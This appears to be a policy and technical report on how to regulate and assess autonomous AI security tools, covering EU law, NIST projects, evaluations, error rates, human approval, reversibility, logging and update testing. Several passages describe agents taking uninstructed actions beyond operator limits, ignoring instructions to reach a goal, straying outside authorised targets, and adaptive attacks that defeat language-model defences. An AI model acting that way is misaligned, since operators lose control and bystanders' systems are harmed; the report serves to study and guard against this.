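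False alarms do more harm when a tool is allowed to act on them. A tool that disconnected a computer after every original alert would be wrong about 1,000 times a day, so the bank would let it act only when its confidence was highest. If it acted 60 times a day and was right 95% of the time, it would still be wrong about 1,100 times a year. A provider that advertises 95% accuracy should therefore also have to state how often its tool acts.

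### The exclusion in the AI Act

The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements will mostly not apply to these tools. Under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components of critical infrastructure, and the Commission's draft guidelines follow the recital. In the examples McCann FitzGerald lists, an AI system that guards the physical perimeter of electricity infrastructure is high-risk, while one that monitors the security of a grid's network is not.

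The draft distinguishes safety components from cybersecurity components, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. A network tool protects computers and data, so its failure harms people only if an attacker then interferes with the equipment. The exclusion is also practical, because other EU laws already deal with security and a long assessment could keep a useful defence out of a plant that needs it.

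The objection is that a security tool can cause physical harm without any attacker. For example, a tool might mistake an engineer's late-night remote session for an intrusion and disconnect the computer that controls a city's pumps. Pressure would then fall, and the drinking water could become contaminated. Such a tool seems to meet the Act's definition of a safety component, despite Recital 55.

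This objection is convincing for tools that can act on control equipment, but much weaker for those that only send alerts. The exclusion would make more sense if it were based on what a tool may do, not on its purpose alone. Addleshaw Goddard reports that in May 2026 the Commission noted proposals to extend the infrastructure category to systems integral to reliability and continuity, but considered it too early to change the list. Such an extension might not cover security tools unless the legislators also changed the exclusion.

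The exclusion does not cover a tool that watches for both intruders and abnormal pressure, because that tool is not solely for cybersecurity. The exclusion also concerns only infrastructure, so a tool that analyses employees' behaviour to find disloyal ones might be high-risk under the Act's employment category, which covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour.

DORA and NIS2 apply to security tools as part of a bank's or water company's software. US model risk guidance for banks excludes generative and agentic AI.

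### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is more likely to apply to a security tool sold in the EU. It covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, together with the cloud functions they depend on. Most of its requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must design products securely and fix flaws during a support period. A bank that writes a tool for its own use is not a manufacturer under the CRA, and a service that runs entirely in the cloud generally falls outside it.

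The CRA requires an outside assessment for firewalls and for systems that detect or prevent intrusions. Manufacturers of software that removes malware or analyses security logs can assess it themselves only if they follow recognised standards. A response tool that blocks intruders may therefore need an outside assessment even though it is exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules. Penetration-testing and patching tools are in neither CRA category.

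But the assessor mainly examines whether the tool itself is secure. One requirement is more relevant to the tool's decisions, as it obliges a product to minimise its negative impact on the availability of services that other devices or networks provide. This seems to cover a response tool that wrongly disconnects a payment server, but the CRA does not specify how often that may happen.

Standards supporting the Cyber Resilience Act may eventually add detail. The first, on general cybersecurity principles, was published on 18 November 2026. More than 30 are being developed, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, and some will set requirements for particular types of product.

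### What NIST proposes

Most published work on AI and security is about protecting AI systems from attack, rather than relying on them to protect something else. A response tool that no intruder can tamper with may still protect badly, for example if it mistakes the monthly payroll run for data theft.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile (Megas et al.) applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The opportunities it lists for defence include automatic lockdowns and alert prioritisation, but it leaves organisations to judge whether a tool is mature enough for their needs.

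The control overlays are more detailed. An overlay adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls to a particular use, and NIST has proposed separate overlays for single agents and groups of agents. The overlays protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they fall under securing AI.

NIST began a third project, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, in February 2026 (*Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). The project supports industry standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Identity matters because a company can't limit or trace what an agent does if the agent logs in with an employee's account.

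None of the three projects has produced a final standard for security agents.

| Project | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft from December 2025, with NIST still reviewing comments |
| Control overlays | A concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no published overlay for agents |
| Agent standards | Two rounds of comments in spring 2026 and a series of blog posts |

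The status of the first two comes from NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page and its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. Their names changed because the US administration told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The spring comment deadlines come from the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The second post in the series on agent identity is Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

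NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) offers more immediate help. This voluntary guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but it may also apply to organisations that deploy them. It introduces the term "control incident" for cases where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. It also recommends recording near-misses, and lists a severity score for control incidents as future work.

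### What evaluations have measured

The largest public test of tools that find and patch flaws was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final, systems from seven teams worked without human help to find and patch flaws planted in widely used open-source software. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge Marks Pivotal Inflection Point for Cyber Defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 (86%) of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11 of them. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152.

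The totals combine seven systems, so a company that bought one should expect lower results. The scoring was lenient about wrong submissions. The rules multiplied a team's points by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of its submissions that were correct, so a team that was wrong half the time kept 94% of its points. This leniency is reasonable in a contest that aims to find as many flaws as possible, but a tool that installed its own patches would need a much stricter rule.

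In a more realistic test, reported in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents carry out penetration tests on a university network of about 8,000 computers. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall. It found nine valid weaknesses, and 82% of its reports were correct, but it raised more false alarms than the professionals and had trouble with tasks that required a graphical interface.

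*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents investigate alerts by having them search security logs to answer questions about simulated attacks. The best model at the time scored 0.37 out of 1. Stronger models have appeared since, but the test is still limited because the agents only answer questions and never disconnect anything.

The most recent result concerns attack. On 1 December 2026, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking range (a simulated network for practice attacks) built by the AI Security Institute, a UK government research body. The range contained no planted flaw. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) concludes that such progress changes the risk for all organisations.

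| Evaluation | Measured | Left unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge | Flaws found and patched, speed, cost | Effects of patches on live services, when a person should approve one |
| ARTEMIS study | Valid and invalid findings, compared with professionals | Rate of harmful or unauthorised actions, results after an update |
| ExCyTIn-Bench | Correct answers about past attacks | Any response, and therefore its harm and reversibility |
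| AI Security Institute's range | Ability to break into a difficult network | Keeping to permitted targets in a real one |

These evaluations mostly measure a tool's capabilities. Before giving a tool access to its network, a company also needs to know what mistakes the tool will make, but few published criteria cover this.

### An acceptable rate of harmful actions

No standard specifies how often a security tool may wrongly disconnect a computer, lock out a customer or break a program. Functional safety engineering has target failure rates, but only for protective functions where engineers can specify what the function must do.

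A criterion would first have to define what counts as a harmful action. If a tool stops a real attack but also cuts off 5,000 customers for an hour, one assessor might count that as a success and another as a failure. The criterion also needs a unit. If the same share of two tools' actions is harmful, a rate per action makes them look equally safe, even though a tool that acts 600 times a day takes ten times as many harmful actions as one that acts 60 times a day.

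The bank can calculate the maximum error rate from the harm it will accept. Suppose it will tolerate one wrongful shutdown of a payment server every five years, and the tool acts on such servers 20 times a year. At most one action in 100 may be wrong. To show this with 95% confidence, the provider needs about 300 correct actions in a row, which would take 15 years of live use. The provider therefore has to use simulations or replay recorded incidents, and the assessor has to judge whether these resemble the bank's network.

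### Attackers who adapt

A detection rate of 99% measures how well a tool detects a fixed set of test attacks, but real attackers change their behaviour when something stops them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

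Some of what a tester needs already exists. The draft standard prEN 18282 requires attack tests for high-risk AI systems. NIST (2026) has published a draft vocabulary, open for comment until 18 December, that classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge and includes a new index of attacks on agents. A tester can use the vocabulary to state which kind of attacker the tool faced.

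There is no agreement on how hard the tester must try. A report of "no successful attacks" could follow an afternoon's work by one person or a month's work by five specialists. A useful report would state the team's skills, how long it worked and what access it had to the tool. It would also include a second attempt, made after the provider had fixed the weaknesses found in the first.

Incident counts can also miss successful attacks. NIST, NSA and CISA do not treat actions that result from an attacker's manipulation as the primary cause of a control incident. An operator that tracked only control incidents could therefore report none in a year when attackers repeatedly tricked its tool into disconnecting servers.

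### Staying within authorised targets

Human penetration testers work under rules of engagement, which list the permitted targets, methods and hours. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) includes a template for these rules. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving agents such limits as instructions. They also recommend restricting agents' network access, where possible to an approved list that a monitored gateway enforces. The gateway matters more because an agent may misread an instruction or ignore it to reach its goal.

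Even a correct list of authorised targets can be hard to apply. For example, a bank may authorise a test of its website without noticing that the login page runs on a supplier's server. A human tester would probably phone the bank to ask. An assessor should check whether the agent stops in such cases.

There is no agreed measure of how well an agent keeps to its limits. A tester could place decoy computers just outside the permitted range and count how often the agent tries to contact them over several hundred runs. Attempts that the gateway blocks should count too. A tool that made 40 attempts, all blocked, would still score poorly because the gateway, rather than the agent, enforced the limit.

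### When a person must approve

Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply to security tools outside the high-risk categories. The draft standard prEN 18229-3 has a clause on cases where people can't intervene in real time, but it doesn't specify which security actions need approval.

One way to decide whether a tool should act at once or wait for an analyst is to compare the harm from two mistakes. Let W be the harm from acting against a harmless event and D the extra harm if a real attack continues until an analyst responds. If the probability of a real attack is p, acting at once causes an average harm of (1 − p)W and waiting causes an average harm of pD. Acting at once causes less harm on average when p is greater than W/(W + D). The table uses invented values for W and D.

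| Computer to disconnect | Cost of a wrongful action (W) | Cost of waiting (D) | Act alone above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's laptop | €200 | €20,000 | 1% |
| Payment server | €100,000 | €300,000 | 25% |
| Pump controller | €5 million | €1 million | 83% |

The calculation assumes that disconnecting the computer stops the attack and that an analyst would decide correctly. It also requires the tool's probabilities to be well calibrated, which the bank has to test. An attacker could trigger false alarms so that the tool causes the outage. A water company may reasonably require approval where people could be injured, whatever the formula gives.

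The harm from waiting, D, depends on staffing. If nobody is on duty at night, D is much larger and the tool may act on weaker evidence. Hiring a night analyst therefore reduces how much autonomy the tool needs, so an assessor should check the staff rota as well as the software.

### Reversibility

A tool can safely have more freedom if someone can undo its mistakes. Reconnecting a laptop takes a minute, but restoring a deleted file depends on a backup, and removing a patch may be difficult if other programs have come to rely on it.

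A command can be reversible even when its effects are not. For example, reconnecting a hospital's laboratory system within ten minutes does not recover the time a patient has lost. NIST's framework includes recovery, and NIST, NSA and CISA recommend checking containment before an agent resumes work after an incident. Neither the framework nor the recommendations define a reversible action or set a time limit for undoing one.

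In an exercise, an assessor can have the tool carry out each type of action and then ask the staff to reverse it. The record should show how long the reversal took, what data were lost, and whether the staff could do it with the tool switched off. A tool that can lock accounts must not be able to lock out the administrators who would have to unlock them.

### Reconstructing why a tool acted

After a wrongful shutdown, the bank needs to know whether the tool had bad data, misjudged good data or followed a badly written rule. The CRA requires products to record relevant internal activity, and ISO/IEC 24970 will add common requirements for logs. CISA advises organisations to store logs on a separate system protected from tampering. This is especially important when the tool under investigation has broad access.

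Neither the CRA nor CISA specifies how much detail is enough to reconstruct a decision. For a response tool, the log would need to include the alert, every record the tool consulted, the model version, the instructions in force, the commands the tool sent and what they changed. It should also include the tool's written reasoning, but only as partial evidence, because a model's stated reasons often leave out what influenced it.

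A tester could give 50 logged actions to analysts who had not seen them before and ask whether the evidence justified each one. If the analysts can't tell in 15 cases, the logs are inadequate even if they contain every field on the list. To find what caused a decision, the provider can also rerun the same version of the model without the suspected record and see whether the decision changes. That only works if the provider keeps old versions of the model, which a company that rents its model may be unable to do.

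### Retesting after updates

Security tools change more often than credit-scoring models, sometimes several times a day. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. The cause was a small data file that specified what the software should look for, not an attack or an intelligent decision by the tool. CrowdStrike's automatic check had passed the file because the check itself contained an error.

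Fully testing every update before release would leave customers exposed in the meantime to the attack that the update is meant to stop. The provider can instead install the update on a small group of computers first, as CrowdStrike promised to do afterwards. If a fault affects one computer in 1,000, a first group of 3,000 has a 95% chance of revealing it. The group must include the kinds of computer that matter, because a test on office laptops would not show how the update affects a pump controller.

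Releasing an update to one group first reveals crashes, but not worse decisions. To detect those, the provider can rerun a fixed set of past incidents several times and look for changed decisions. A penetration-testing agent's limits also need to be retested when it gets a new model, because a more capable agent may reach computers that the old one could not. No standard for security tools specifies which changes require which of these tests, or how long the first group should run an update before everyone gets it.

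### Independent test environments

Most of these tests require a network that the tester can safely damage. Providers have their own test networks, but they also choose what happens in them. The US non-profit MITRE runs the best-known independent alternative for defensive products, the ATT&CK Evaluations, which imitate the behaviour of known attackers. MITRE began counting false alarms in 2024. Participation is voluntary, and three large providers, Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks, did not take part in 2025.

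A test environment for autonomous tools would need attackers who adapt and test cases that providers had not seen. It would also need ordinary users, because testers cannot measure how often a tool interrupts legitimate work on a network that contains only attacks. For a water company, it would need real controllers connected to pumps, or a good simulation of them. NIST, NSA and CISA advise using AI for red-team tests only where stray actions cannot harm critical systems, and leave the testing of critical systems to future work.

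Until such an environment exists, the company can start by running the tool in its own network without permission to act. The tool records what it would have done, and analysts compare this with what they did. Suppose it proposes 400 disconnections in three months and the analysts find that 12 would have been wrong, three of them on pump controllers. The company could then let it disconnect laptops but not pump controllers. The trial cannot show how attackers or staff would have reacted to the disconnections, because none took place.
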